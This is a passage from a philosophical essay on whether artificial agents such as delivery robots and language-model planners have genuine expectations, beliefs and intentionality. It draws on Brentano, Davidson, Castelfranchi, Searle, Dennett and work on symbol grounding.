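# Do artificial agents have genuine expectations? Intentionality, error and understanding

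## The question and the systems it concerns

People who build and use artificial agents describe them in mental terms, saying that a navigation program thinks a road is open or that a robot expected a step where there was none. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether such descriptions are ever literally true of a machine or are only a convenient way to talk about it. The disagreement is easiest to see when the agent gets something wrong.

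In an invented case, a delivery robot has to bring a parcel to a house on the far side of a stream. Its stored map shows a footbridge, but a crew removed the bridge last night and nobody updated the map. The robot comes in three versions.

Version A is only a planner. It searches the map for the shortest path from the depot to the house, outputs a route over the footbridge, and stops. It has no sensors, so it cannot detect what happens afterwards at the stream. If it is run again tomorrow on the same map, it will output the same route.

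Version B has a camera and wheel sensors. Several times a second, it uses the map and its own motor commands to compute where it should be a moment later and roughly what the camera should pick up from there. At the bank it runs into a barrier that the crew left behind. The motor commands called for half a metre of progress, but the sensors register none. The gap between the computed and measured values passes a threshold, so the program marks the crossing as blocked and plans a new route over the road bridge upstream.

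Version C plans in text using a language model, a neural network that produces writing. A line of the model's output might be an instruction for the robot to cross the footbridge and follow the lane to number 14. The model can also query a mapping tool. If the tool has fresh data, it may return an error message (no crossing at this location), and the next plan uses a different route. If the tool's data are as old as the map, it returns no error and the plan stays the same.

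Did it expect the bridge to be there? Version A produced a route that works only if the bridge is there, but a printed timetable that lists a cancelled train is wrong in much the same way. What happened to version B at the barrier looks more like a disappointed expectation, though a thermostat also compares two values and acts on the difference. Version C can output the sentence "I expected the bridge to be there". From a person, that would be good evidence of an expectation, but a system that learned from vast amounts of human writing might produce the same sentence whether or not anything inside it corresponded to the words.

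The case is close to real practice. On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres on Mars along routes that an AI model had planned from orbital images and slope data. Engineers ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover before sending them, according to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). The planner had no ground-level pictures, but the engineers did. Anthropic, whose model planned the routes, says in *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* that these pictures gave the engineers a clearer view of sand ripples beside a narrow corridor, and that they adjusted the route there. Between the planned waypoints, the rover's own navigation system can steer around obstacles. So one drive combined a planner that worked from a stored picture, rather like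 A or C, with an onboard system closer to B.

### Aboutness, content and attitudes

Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*. The term has no special connection to intending to act. A memory of the footbridge and a wish that someone would put it back are both about the footbridge.

Franz Brentano brought the idea of intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* identifies three theses in his account: mental states are directed at things other than themselves; those things have "intentional inexistence"; and all mental states, and only mental states, are directed in this way. Scholars still disagree about whether "intentional inexistence" means that the objects exist in the mind or that they need not exist at all. By 1911, Brentano was puzzled that thinking, unlike an ordinary relation, requires the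 thinker to exist but not the thing thought of. A robot cannot cross a footbridge that is gone, but a resident can still think about the bridge and set out intending to cross it.

Brentano claimed that only mental states have intentionality, or aboutness, but a paper map is about the bridge it shows and has no mind. A common reply is that the map has only derived intentionality, which comes from the people who draw and read maps, whereas a thought has original intentionality, which does not come from anyone else. Whether a robot's internal states have original or derived intentionality is a separate dispute.

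A state that is about something also has *content*, which is what it conveys about the world and so determines what would make it correct or incorrect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* compares this to the contents of a newspaper rather than those of a bucket. The robot's map has the content that a footbridge crosses the stream at a particular spot, so it is correct there if and only if a footbridge does cross. The map was correct there yesterday but is incorrect today, although the stored map has not changed.

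The same entry points out that a thing can mislead without being wrong. A car in the driveway may lead you to think that your neighbour is home when she is out, but the car is neither accurate nor inaccurate. Similarly, if an internal state sent the robot to a bare riverbank, that does not yet prove that the state was *incorrect*. It might only have misled the robot, as the car misled you.

Believing, hoping and doubting are *propositional attitudes*, which are states directed at something that can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives them the form "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P the proposition. If a courier believes that a footbridge is standing, a resident hopes that it is and an engineer doubts it, they have different attitudes to the same proposition. Belief in this sense does not require reflection, so a courier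 who heads for the bridge without thinking about it still believes that it is there.

Beliefs and desires differ in what happens when the world doesn't match them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* likens beliefs to assertions and desires to commands. With the bridge gone, the courier's belief that it is standing is false, while a desire that it be standing is unsatisfied. A delivery robot has states that might count as either, since its map functions as a record of how things are and its delivery address as a target. Expecting belongs with belief, because to expect something is to take it to be so, or to be coming, and the world can then fulfil or disappoint the expectation. Whether expecting takes more than making a prediction is disputed.

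### How a language-model agent works

Versions A and B need little explanation because finding a short path on a map and comparing a computed position with a measured one are both routine programming tasks. Version C needs a longer explanation.

A language model consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength, or weight. It operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens so far:

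$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

Given "The robot reached the stream and crossed the", a model might assign a probability of 0.6 to "bridge" and 0.2 to "water", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens (the figures are made up). A program then selects a token, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. Repeating this produces sentences and whole plans.

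The 0.6 is the probability that a certain word comes next in a text, which is different from the probability that a bridge stands at a certain spot. Inferring the second from the first requires an argument.

The weights come from training, which has two main stages. In *pretraining*, developers run the network over text, often trillions of words of it, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. *Post-training* adjusts the weights further, using example conversations and human rankings of alternative answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for results a program can verify, for instance in mathematics or code. The final probabilities therefore reflect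 what people ranked highly and what passed a program's checks, as well as what people tend to write.

This bears on a popular argument that language models cannot reason, believe or expect, because they are trained to predict the next token and so that is all they do. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. They seem right that the argument leaves out post-training and confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. But rebutting this argument gives no positive reason to think that version C expects anything.

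Additional software, which developers call scaffolding, turns a language model into an agent. When C outputs a query in the format that the mapping tool accepts, the scaffolding runs the query and adds the tool's reply to the model's *context*, the text it receives as input on its next run. The model then computes its probabilities from text that includes the error message. This makes routes over the footbridge less probable, and the model produces a different plan.

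The weights usually stay fixed. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes this to the cost and complexity of continual updates, and concludes that a frozen model can adapt only through its input. If someone clears C's context overnight, C starts the next day with the same weights and old map, and may well head for the same missing bridge. An agent can avoid this by saving notes to a file that the scaffolding loads next time.

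Some recent systems do update their weights while in use. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared adapting through records kept in context with adapting through weight updates. They used 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a simulated laboratory. The agent, a fairly small model, met the tasks one after another and was scored only on attempts at a task made before it had adapted to that task. It succeeded 28.8% of the time on average when nothing carried over from earlier attempts. The best variant with records of earlier attempts in its context reached 49.4%, and adding weight updates by reinforcement learning raised that to 51.6%.

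The logs of those runs are more relevant to the bridge case than the scores. Agents with past attempts in context looked things up less often, which saved effort, but they also often skipped inspecting and verifying the current task. Weight updates helped restore this checking. The experiment tested only one model, so the pattern may not hold for larger ones. Still, it shows how a record of past attempts can improve overall performance while leading an agent to skip the check that would reveal the record is out of date.

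### Outside training

A situation is *outside training* when it differs in kind from those developers trained the model on. Millière and Buckner explain this with two terms from statistics. Interpolation means making predictions for cases that resemble the training examples closely enough, and extrapolation means making them for cases where the examples give little or no support. What counts as close enough depends on the measure of similarity, so the boundary is not sharp.

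Models can also succeed on inputs unlike those they were trained on. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which models trained only on sentences with adjacent subjects and verbs still made the verb agree with its subject when many words separated them. In other cases, small changes in the wording of a task have sharply reduced performance. To find out whether a model can handle a particular kind of change, one has to test it on that kind of change.

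Pretraining text almost certainly describes many demolished and washed-out bridges, so the missing footbridge is not a clear example of a situation outside version C's training. The fault lies in an old record. Now suppose that version B's camera software learned from pictures of dry paths in daylight and has to classify a flooded bank at dusk. That scene is outside its training, and a new map would not fix the problem, because the weak point is the learned link between images and labels. Both robots may end up at the water's edge, but their errors have different causes and need different remedies.

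### Questions to keep apart

Whether the robot expected the bridge is several questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

One issue is whether anything in the system is about the world. Something in each version corresponds to the footbridge: a line in a data file, a computed position, or a pattern of activity in a network. Is it about the footbridge in its own right, or only in the way that ink on a map is?

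Whether such a state is also an attitude is a separate question. A railway timetable, for example, is about trains but does not expect them. Goldstein and Levinstein, in work that Millière and Buckner discuss, find good evidence that language models have internal states that meet the main conditions for representation. They consider it debatable whether those states are beliefs, partly because a model's answers change with the wording of the prompt.

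Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, sets aside consciousness and demanding theories of content, and asks whether belief and desire, in a lightweight sense, apply to language models. He argues that limited and graded attributions of such states may be warranted, but concedes that anyone who thinks a system must first satisfy a demanding theory of content will find his case incomplete. Philosophers disagree about version C largely because some think an attitude requires a state that is already about the world in its own right, while others think a pattern of behaviour that makes the attribution useful is enough.

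A correct answer does not by itself show that a system knows or understands something. If the crew went to the wrong stream and the footbridge is still standing, versions A, B and C all get the bridge right, through the same processing that would otherwise have got it wrong. A courier who relied on a map that nobody had checked for years might also be right about the bridge, but one could still ask whether she knew it was there or was just lucky. Version C might write a faultless paragraph on why a wheeled robot cannot cross a gap and then plan a route across one, and neither output would settle what it understands. Millière and Buckner warn that a model can succeed by exploiting a superficial regularity, or fail because of an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test.

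## Expectation, prediction and surprise

A printed tide table gives the height of the water in a harbour for every hour of the coming year, and a storm surge can make any of its figures wrong. If a prediction is any output or internal state that assigns values or probabilities to something not yet observed, the table is full of predictions, but nobody would say that it expects high water at six.

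A simple thermostat falls short for a different reason. It acts, turning on the boiler when the room is colder than the setting, but it compares the setting only with the current temperature. Nothing in it corresponds to a temperature it has yet to measure. A dog that runs to the door when it hears a car comes closer to having an expectation than either device. Its behaviour concerns someone out of sight, it has put itself where it wants to be, and it will act differently if a stranger walks in. A woman waiting for a friend has laid a second plate, looks at the clock when the train is late, and can say whom she is waiting for.

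These cases suggest four conditions on expecting something. The state must be about something unobserved, which may lie in the future or just out of view, like the far end of a footbridge. It must help prepare action. The agent must be ready to be surprised if things turn out otherwise, and must have some interest in how they turn out.

People sometimes say that someone expects something even when not all four conditions are met. Someone who reads a weather page may expect rain in Lima tomorrow, do nothing about it and not care. She would pack a raincoat if she were flying there, so her expectation is still weakly linked to action. It is harder to say what interest she has in whether it rains.

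### An expectation is of something

Ludwig Wittgenstein found a puzzle in the condition on content, although it looks like the easy one. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he remarks that a wish seems already to know what would satisfy it, and a thought what would make it true, even when that thing is not there at all. The woman's expectation already determines what would fulfil it, although her friend has not arrived and may never arrive. Wittgenstein calls expectations, plans, wishes and suspicions "unsatisfied". The word describes how they relate to the world, whatever they feel like. An expectation is unsatisfied because it is an expectation of something.

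Wittgenstein's example of a colour suggests that no special mechanism is needed to tie an expectation to an event that does not exist. If someone says falsely that a thing is red, then red is what the thing fails to be, and the same word describes the claim and the missing colour. In the same way, "her friend comes at seven" describes both what the woman expects and what would fulfil her expectation. Wittgenstein also remarks that a sign by itself seems dead and that it is alive in use. The figures in a tide table, for example, are just ink until a sailor plans by them. The values that version B computes have a use inside the robot, since its program compares them with measurements and steers by the result. The remark does not settle whether that is the kind of use that matters.

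Wittgenstein's point about dogs shows how much an expectation can depend on its surroundings. Murphy's course notes *Donald Davidson* relay his point that we can say a dog anticipates a beating from its master, but not that it anticipates one tomorrow. Nothing the dog does now would show that it expects the beating tomorrow rather than next week. A woman expecting a friend on Thursday, by contrast, can buy food for that day, and she will change her plans if the friend writes to say Friday. A robot's scheduling software can store Thursday's date next to a delivery, which gives the robot something the dog lacks, but a printed calendar can hold the same record. The stored date can contribute to an expectation only if it affects what the robot does.

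### Forecasts joined to goals

The Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi and his colleagues treat an agent's interest in the outcome as central to expectation. They start from an ambiguity in the word "expectation", which can mean a hope or fear, a forecast, or both, according to *Research Themes*, a page from MindRACES, a project on anticipatory behaviour. In *Mind as an Anticipatory Device* (2005), Castelfranchi breaks expectations down into beliefs, which vary in strength, and goals, which vary in value.

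Suppose the woman is nearly sure that her friend will come and badly wants her to. If the friend stays away, she is disappointed. If she had been dreading the visit, she would be relieved. If she had not cared either way, she would just correct her forecast. The forecast and its failure are the same in all three cases, so a theory based only on the forecast cannot explain why her reactions differ. Adding a goal to the theory explains the difference, and also suggests that disappointment should grow with both how sure she was and how much she cared.

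Human expectations often involve more than this. In *The mind and the future*, Miceli and Castelfranchi (2002) call a blend of hope and forecast a "hope-cast". When the event doesn't happen, people feel a sense of injustice as well as loss. Someone whose friend forgets her birthday may feel that the friend owed her a call, which is a stronger reaction than noting that a likely and welcome event did not occur.

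The basic analysis doesn't require a living body or a language. Lorini, Piunti and colleagues use it in *Anticipation and Emotions for Goal Directed Agents* to define architectures for artificial agents in which a mismatch between what an agent anticipated and what occurred plays a part in learning, attention, belief revision and the control of action. They count surprise, disappointment and relief among the emotions that such mismatches involve. On this account, a machine can have expectations if it can have beliefs and goals, but people disagree about whether a map record and a delivery address are enough like a belief and a goal. The analysis also classes the reader's indifferent forecast about Lima as only a prediction, which is partly a decision about how to use the word "expectation".

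### The argument from surprise

In *Rational Animals*, Donald Davidson argues that a creature without language has no beliefs, and therefore no expectations.

Davidson begins with a story of Norman Malcolm's. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, the cat swerves up a maple without the dog seeing, and the dog barks up at the oak. Malcolm says that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. But the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. A person can believe that the cat is in the oak without believing that it is in the oldest tree, but nothing seems to settle which the dog believes. It is also hard to see how the dog could think of anything *as a tree* without many other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and burn. Davidson admits that these points show only that there probably can't be much thought without language. He turns to surprise to argue for the stronger conclusion that there can't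 be any.

He believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. He is surprised. For that, it is not enough that he had the belief and then lost it. He has to be aware of the contrast between what he believed and what he believes now. A loud bang, by comparison, can startle someone who had no beliefs about bangs. In steps, the argument runs:

1. A creature with any propositional attitude has beliefs, and a creature with beliefs can be surprised.
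2. To be surprised is to become aware that something one believed was false.
3. That awareness is a belief about a belief, so it requires the concept of belief.
4. Only a creature with language can have the concept of belief.
5. So only a creature with language has beliefs or any other propositional attitude.

Davidson claims that having any single belief requires a large stock of beliefs, and that nobody could have such a stock without being open to some surprises of this kind. He does not mean that a second thought accompanies every belief.

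A creature might take a coin to be in its pocket, find the pocket empty, and from then on take the coin not to be there, without ever registering that it had been wrong. Davidson has to say that this creature never believed anything, because he holds that anything with beliefs must have the idea of being right or wrong. Someone who thinks that dogs have simple beliefs will deny this. Davidson's step from belief to surprise therefore relies on a view of belief that his opponents do not share.

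The two sides may be talking about different states. Marcus argues in *‘Belief’ and Belief* that the word "belief" has several related senses. If a man fires a gun because he "believed" it was empty, the word may mean only that he took it to be empty and was wrong. It may also mean that he thought so but knew he wasn't sure, in which case he should have checked. Marcus holds that only a rational creature can believe in the second sense, because it includes an awareness that one's evidence is weak. He adds that even in the first sense, "belief" does not typically refer to the same state in animals as in adult humans. If so, Davidson could be right about human belief, and the dog could have a different kind of state that we also call belief. This is a reasonable reply to the animal cases, but it leaves open whether the dog's state is enough for expectation.

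**Surprise and false belief.** A woman opens her front door and finds a goat on the step. She is surprised, but it seems strange to say she already believed that no goat, camel or piano was there. Roberto Casati and Elena Pasquinelli have proposed that some expectations are short-lived and form only when something seems out of place. On that view, her surprise does not show that she had a stored belief about goats before she opened the door.

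This does limited damage to Davidson's argument, because he says it requires only that some surprises involve a false prior belief. It matters more to anyone who wants to use surprise as a test. If an expectation can form at the moment of the mismatch, a surprised reaction is poor evidence of what the agent expected beforehand.

**From awareness to a concept.** On a demanding reading of "the concept of belief", a child has the concept only when she understands that someone else can have a false picture of the world and act on it. In the classic tests, children see an object move while another person is away and have to say where that person will look for it. Most pass at around four. But children of two and three already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed". It would be odd to deny that they have beliefs, so on this reading one can have beliefs without the concept, and one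 step of the argument fails. Some psychologists argue from studies of where infants look that the understanding is present much earlier, before speech, although attempts to replicate such results have had mixed success. If they are right, the concept does not require language, and a different step fails.

On a less demanding reading, which suits Davidson better, having the concept only requires grasping that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. This fits what he writes about the coin, and a two-year-old might plausibly grasp it. But on this reading, having the concept no longer obviously requires language.

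In 1992, Karen Wynn published experiments with infants of about five months. An infant saw a toy go behind a screen and then a second toy join it. When the screen came down, it revealed either two toys or only one, and infants looked longer when there was one. Experimenters have found similar effects in monkeys, which never learn to speak. If an infant represents two toys, sees one, and revises its representation to match what it sees, then perhaps it already has the thin concept.

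Davidson can reply by distinguishing surprise from being startled. Longer looking shows that the infant's brain registered a mismatch, but not that the infant became aware of having been mistaken. However, this reply makes surprise very hard to detect in a creature without language. Davidson discusses Donald Weiss's invented case of Arthur, a superdog from another planet who grows up alone and without language. Arthur heats a new metal and finds that it won't bend. He paces about, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson agrees that if Arthur is surprised, he has reflective thoughts. To keep his conclusion, Davidson would have to deny that Arthur is surprised, which the story makes difficult.

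Crediting the infants with the thin concept also raises a difficulty. Version B also computes what it should find, gets a different measurement and lets the measurement override the computation. If that is enough for the thin concept, version B has it, and so do many factory controllers. Most people who accept the infant evidence would want to add a requirement, perhaps that the infant can use what it has learned in many other ways.

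The language step also lacks a proof. Davidson argues that speakers who understand each other must share the idea of an objective world, so language is enough to give them the contrast between belief and truth. He still needs to show that language is the only way to acquire that contrast, and writes, "I confess I do not know how to show this." He offers an analogy instead. Someone bolted to the ground could tell the direction of an object but not its distance, and would need a second viewpoint to locate it. Similarly, he suggests, two creatures who respond to the same object and to each other can come to think of the object as being a certain way regardless of what either of them believes about it.

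### Having the word "belief"

Version C seems likely to pass a test based on language. It can output "I believed the bridge was there, and I was wrong", define false belief and correct a user who confuses being wrong with being unlucky. A person who did all this would immediately meet Davidson's criterion.

But Davidson counts speech as evidence because understanding a speaker means thinking of the same things that she does. Murphy illustrates the idea with two monkeys that scream at lions. One day, in poor light, one of them responds to a lion as if it were a gazelle, and the other, which can see the lion, witnesses a wrong response. The example works only if both monkeys are in contact with the lion. Version C is in contact with its users through text, but its only contact with the footbridge is through other people's writing and whatever a mapping tool returns. If the tool gets its data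 from a camera at the stream, Version C has a real but indirect connection to the footbridge. Davidson doesn't say how direct the connection has to be. People talk sensibly about places they have only read about, but they have encountered many other things first-hand.

Davidson's remarks on a heat-seeking missile suggest another doubt. Someone who knew nothing of engineering might explain the missile's path by saying that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane. Davidson thinks this observer could be justified but would still be wrong, because the desires and beliefs of the people who built the missile explain its movements. Perhaps version C likewise outputs "I expected the bridge" because people who expected things wrote sentences like that. The parallel is imperfect because the missile's builders wanted to destroy aeroplanes, whereas most of the people whose writing C was trained on had no view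 about this footbridge. Davidson also says that a thinking creature must have a rich range of behaviour, which the missile lacks, and a language model has a wide range of verbal behaviour.

Skill with the word "belief" may also come in two kinds. In *Awareness of Belief*, Butterfill (2001) distinguishes "mindreading", knowing how people acquire beliefs and what they do as a result, from "interpreting", using beliefs to explain why an action made sense. He compares the mindreader to someone who can follow a map to the university, and can tell a good map from a bad one, but doesn't know why following a map works. A mindreader could know that Molly believes it is raining and Tom believes it isn't, and predict who will take an umbrella, without understanding that one of them must be wrong. So predicting correctly what Molly will do is not enough to show that a model grasps the difference between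 belief and truth.

We would learn more from what version C does next than from what it writes about belief. A courier who finds that one bridge on her map is gone will start to wonder about the others. If the error message changes only the current route, C has swapped one state for another, as in the coin case but without the surprise. If C then checks every other crossing from the same survey, the *falsity* of the old record is affecting its behaviour. This would not be proof, since a programmer could write the same check as a rule, but it is the kind of behaviour that the concept of a false belief ought to make possible.

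### Predicting text and choosing outputs

Version C's output probabilities are the other candidate for an expectation, because they concern something that has not happened yet, but that is the next word of a text rather than the state of a bridge.

A base model, one that has only been pretrained, can easily predict a text correctly when the text doesn't match the world. Suppose that its input is "According to the 1950 guidebook, walkers can cross the stream by a" and it gives "bridge" a high probability. If the guidebook does say "bridge", the prediction was right, even if the bridge fell down in 1960. Facts about the world can help a model to predict text, so a model may well have internal states that carry information about bridges. Those states would be better candidates for expectations than next-word probabilities.

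Reinforcement learning changes what the probabilities are for. It trains the model as a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of choosing each action in each situation. Here the situation is the text so far and the actions are tokens. A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose that 70% of the footbridges on maps of a certain age are still standing, and a model with no other information must output either "standing" or "gone". Let $q$ be the probability it gives to "standing". Training on accurate reports, with the usual pretraining objective, favours the $q$ that maximises

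$$0.7\ln q + 0.3\ln(1-q),$$

which is $q = 0.7$. The output probability matches the share of bridges still standing. Now suppose that a trainer gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. The average reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. The best policy outputs "standing" every time, although nearly a third of the bridges are gone.

The policy can even give the highest probability to the answer that is probably wrong. Suppose it loses five points whenever a robot drives to a missing bridge. Answering "standing" then earns $0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 5 = -0.8$ on average, while answering "gone" earns 0.3. The best policy therefore always outputs "gone", although any given bridge is probably standing. A cautious person might do the same, and we would not conclude that she expected the bridge to be missing.

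Trained models rarely reach these extremes, partly because developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its pretrained version. Their probabilities may mix forecast and choice in ways that are hard to separate. A probability of 0.98 for the word "cross" in version C's plan therefore means that C is very likely to output "cross". It doesn't measure how likely C takes the bridge to be standing, if C has any view on that, and how such figures relate to degrees of belief is a separate question.

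### The three robots at the stream

Version A meets few of the conditions. Its map record concerns a bridge it has not observed, and its route helps prepare someone's action. But the robot cannot register that the bridge is missing, so it could not be surprised even in the sense of detecting a mismatch. It has no stake in the delivery beyond an address that marks where its route search ends. If the tide table has no expectations, it is hard to see why version A should have any.

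Version B is a better candidate for having an expectation, though not the one people would naturally attribute to it. The prediction that failed at the barrier was about the robot's own movement. If the crew had put the same barrier in front of a sound footbridge, the robot would still have stopped, marked the crossing as blocked and turned back. If version B expected anything at that moment, it expected to keep moving. The program had used the map record of the bridge earlier, to choose the route.

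Version B has rough counterparts of both ingredients in Castelfranchi's analysis: a forecast of its progress and a goal that the progress serves. The short-lived expectations that Casati and Pasquinelli describe are a poor fit, because version B keeps computing its predictions whether or not anything surprising happens. Davidson would deny that version B has any expectations, because it marks the crossing as blocked and carries on without registering that the old record was false.

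Version C has the richest record of what it supposedly expected, since its plan mentions the footbridge in words and the robot's movements follow the plan. But the sentence "I expected the bridge to be there" needs checking before anyone treats it as a report. An engineer could run C twice, once with a map showing the footbridge and once with a map showing no crossing, return the same error message both times, and ask whether it had expected a bridge. If C outputs "yes" in both runs, the answer depends on the error message and not on anything C had relied on. Different answers would be better evidence that C is reporting an expectation, although C might produce them by rereading the map in its context and inferring what it must have expected.

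## Original and derived intentionality

A hiker finds a footbridge marked on an old map and sets off to cross the stream there. The mark has only derived intentionality, so if everybody forgot how to read maps, it would just be a short black line. But the hiker's thought seems to be about a bridge, rather than a ditch, without anyone having to interpret it that way.

One reason to think that something must have original intentionality is that a chain of derivation has to end somewhere. If the mark got its aboutness from the hiker's thought, that thought got its aboutness from someone else's, and so on without end, nothing would be about anything.

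*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet 2026) connects the distinction with error. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there is none is mistaken, but on Keshet's account a thermometer that shows 22°C in a much colder room only malfunctions. Version A of the delivery robot fits neither description well. It does not malfunction, because its search works as its programmers intended and finds the shortest path on the map. If A is not mistaken either, then only the people who relied on its route are mistaken.

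### The Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment is the best-known argument that running a program cannot give a machine original intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* (2004) describes a man who knows only English, alone in a room with English instructions for manipulating strings of Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He matches the characters by shape and passes back others as the instructions direct. The people outside take him for a native speaker, but he doesn't know what the questions are about, or even that they are questions.

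Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains and Programs*, uses the case to argue that running a program is never enough by itself for intentionality. In steps:

1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the program.
3. The man does not understand Chinese.
4. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.
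5. The result does not depend on which program he runs or where the symbols come from, so no program is enough for understanding anything.

Searle allows that a machine could think. He takes it as a fact that brains produce intentionality through their causal powers, and concludes that an artificial thinker would need causal powers equal to a brain's. In a later *Scientific American* article, Searle (1990) distinguishes the question of whether a machine could think just by running a program from the question of what some physical machine could do.

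The *systems reply* rejects premise 2 because the man is only one part of the system that runs the program, which also includes the rulebook and paper. A Chinese speaker understands Chinese even though none of her neurons does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, so if he doesn't understand Chinese, it can't either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, he also objects that the reply would imply that minds are everywhere, since one could describe even a stomach as processing information.

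John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, defended the systems reply in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He calls the man Mr. Hyde and the process in his head Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde understands no Chinese, but McCarthy holds that Jekyll does, provided that other conditions for understanding are met. This seems a fair answer to the memorising move, because a process inside a person can have properties that the person lacks. But it doesn't show that Jekyll understands anything, since that depends on the other conditions, and people who disagree about the room will disagree about those too.

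Proponents of the *robot reply* accept that a program in a sealed room understands nothing but reject step 5, the claim that the source of the symbols makes no difference. If engineers put the program in a robot with a camera and wheels, so that a certain symbol appears when a bridge is in front of the camera, perhaps that symbol means "bridge" to the robot. Searle first responds that this concedes his main point, since it adds causal contact with the world to the program. He then puts the man inside the robot. Some of the shapes the man receives now come from the camera and some he hands out turn the wheels, but he doesn't know this and still understands nothing. The first response is correct but limited. In the second, Searle again looks for understanding in the man, so anyone who sides with McCarthy will find it no more convincing than the original argument.

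For Searle, version A's record of the footbridge is about the footbridge only in the way that the ink on the hiker's map is. Giving A version B's camera would not change his verdict.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett thought that the distinction between original and derived intentionality was a mistake. His own account starts from how we predict behaviour. We could in principle predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits, though this would take far too long, or from the design of its program. It is more practical to treat the computer as a rational player who knows the position and wants to win, and to ask what such a player would do. Dennett calls this taking the *intentional stance*. He held that a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and desires, and that there is no further fact about whether it *really* has them.

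This is a form of interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it has them. A good explanation makes accurate predictions across a wide range of circumstances and is easy to use. The hypothesis that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is easy to use, but it predicts very little because we have no independent way to tell when an apple wants to fall. By contrast, if we suppose that a friend wants coffee, we can predict that she will buy one, that she won't want another after her third, and that she may want one tomorrow.

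A person fooled for an hour by ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, might think that beliefs and desires best explained its replies. Lederman and Mahowald point out that treating ELIZA as a lookup table predicts its behaviour better, including its blunders, so an interpretationist can say that the person was mistaken.

Version A does rather poorly by these measures. We can predict its output correctly and easily by assuming that it believes the footbridge is standing and wants the shortest route. But that assumption covers hardly any other circumstances, and we can predict just as much from "it finds the shortest path on its map", which doesn't mention belief. Dennett was willing to attribute beliefs even to a thermostat, and thought that richer systems differ from it by degree, with no point at which real belief begins.

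His argument against original intentionality uses a drinks machine that he calls the "two-bitser", after an American slang term for a quarter. The machine has a mechanism that goes into a certain state, Q, when someone inserts a US quarter. If a metal slug of the right size and weight puts it into Q, it has made a sort of mistake. If the owner ships the machine to Panama, its job there is to accept quarter-balboas, which are physically so similar to US quarters that they also put the mechanism into Q. A US quarter that puts it into Q now counts as an error, although the mechanism hasn't changed. What Q means, and which events are errors, depends on how people use the machine.

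Searle could accept all of this, since he thinks that a drinks machine has only derived intentionality. Dennett claims, more controversially, that people are in the same position. He imagines someone who wants to be frozen until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to look after the capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid other robots and make plans that its builder never thought of. If its states have only derived intentionality because they ultimately serve the builder's ends, then ours have only derived intentionality too, because natural selection built us, in effect, to preserve our genes.

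The comparison is not exact, because the builder has thoughts about the future and natural selection has no thoughts at all. If derived intentionality has to come from someone's mind, then the intentionality natural selection gave us is original. Dennett can accept this and lose little, because training might then give a robot original intentionality, as evolution gave it to us. Theories of content based on function develop this idea in detail. But he can't accept that something inside the hiker's head determines what her thought is about, regardless of her history and surroundings.

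Dennett's Panama example can be applied to version A as well. Suppose the delivery firm sells a copy of the software and map file to a company in another town, where the lanes have exactly the same layout. The same record is now about a different footbridge, and it is correct if that bridge is standing. Searle would see this as confirmation that the record has no meaning of its own. Dennett would say that what a courier's thought is about also depends on which town she is in, and that A differs from her in how little it can do with its record.

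### Learning from text alone

Version C works with text and was trained only on text. Such a system faces what Stevan Harnad, in 1990, called the *symbol grounding problem*. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would find characters defined only by other characters, and would never learn which ones refer to a horse or a river. Harnad proposed connecting some basic symbols to an ability to recognise things through the senses, and building the other symbols from those.

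Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An extremely clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in her place. It can manage small talk, but then the remaining islander says that a bear is chasing him and asks for advice, adding that he has some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller conclude that it can't help, because one cannot learn what words mean from their form alone. They define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate with them.

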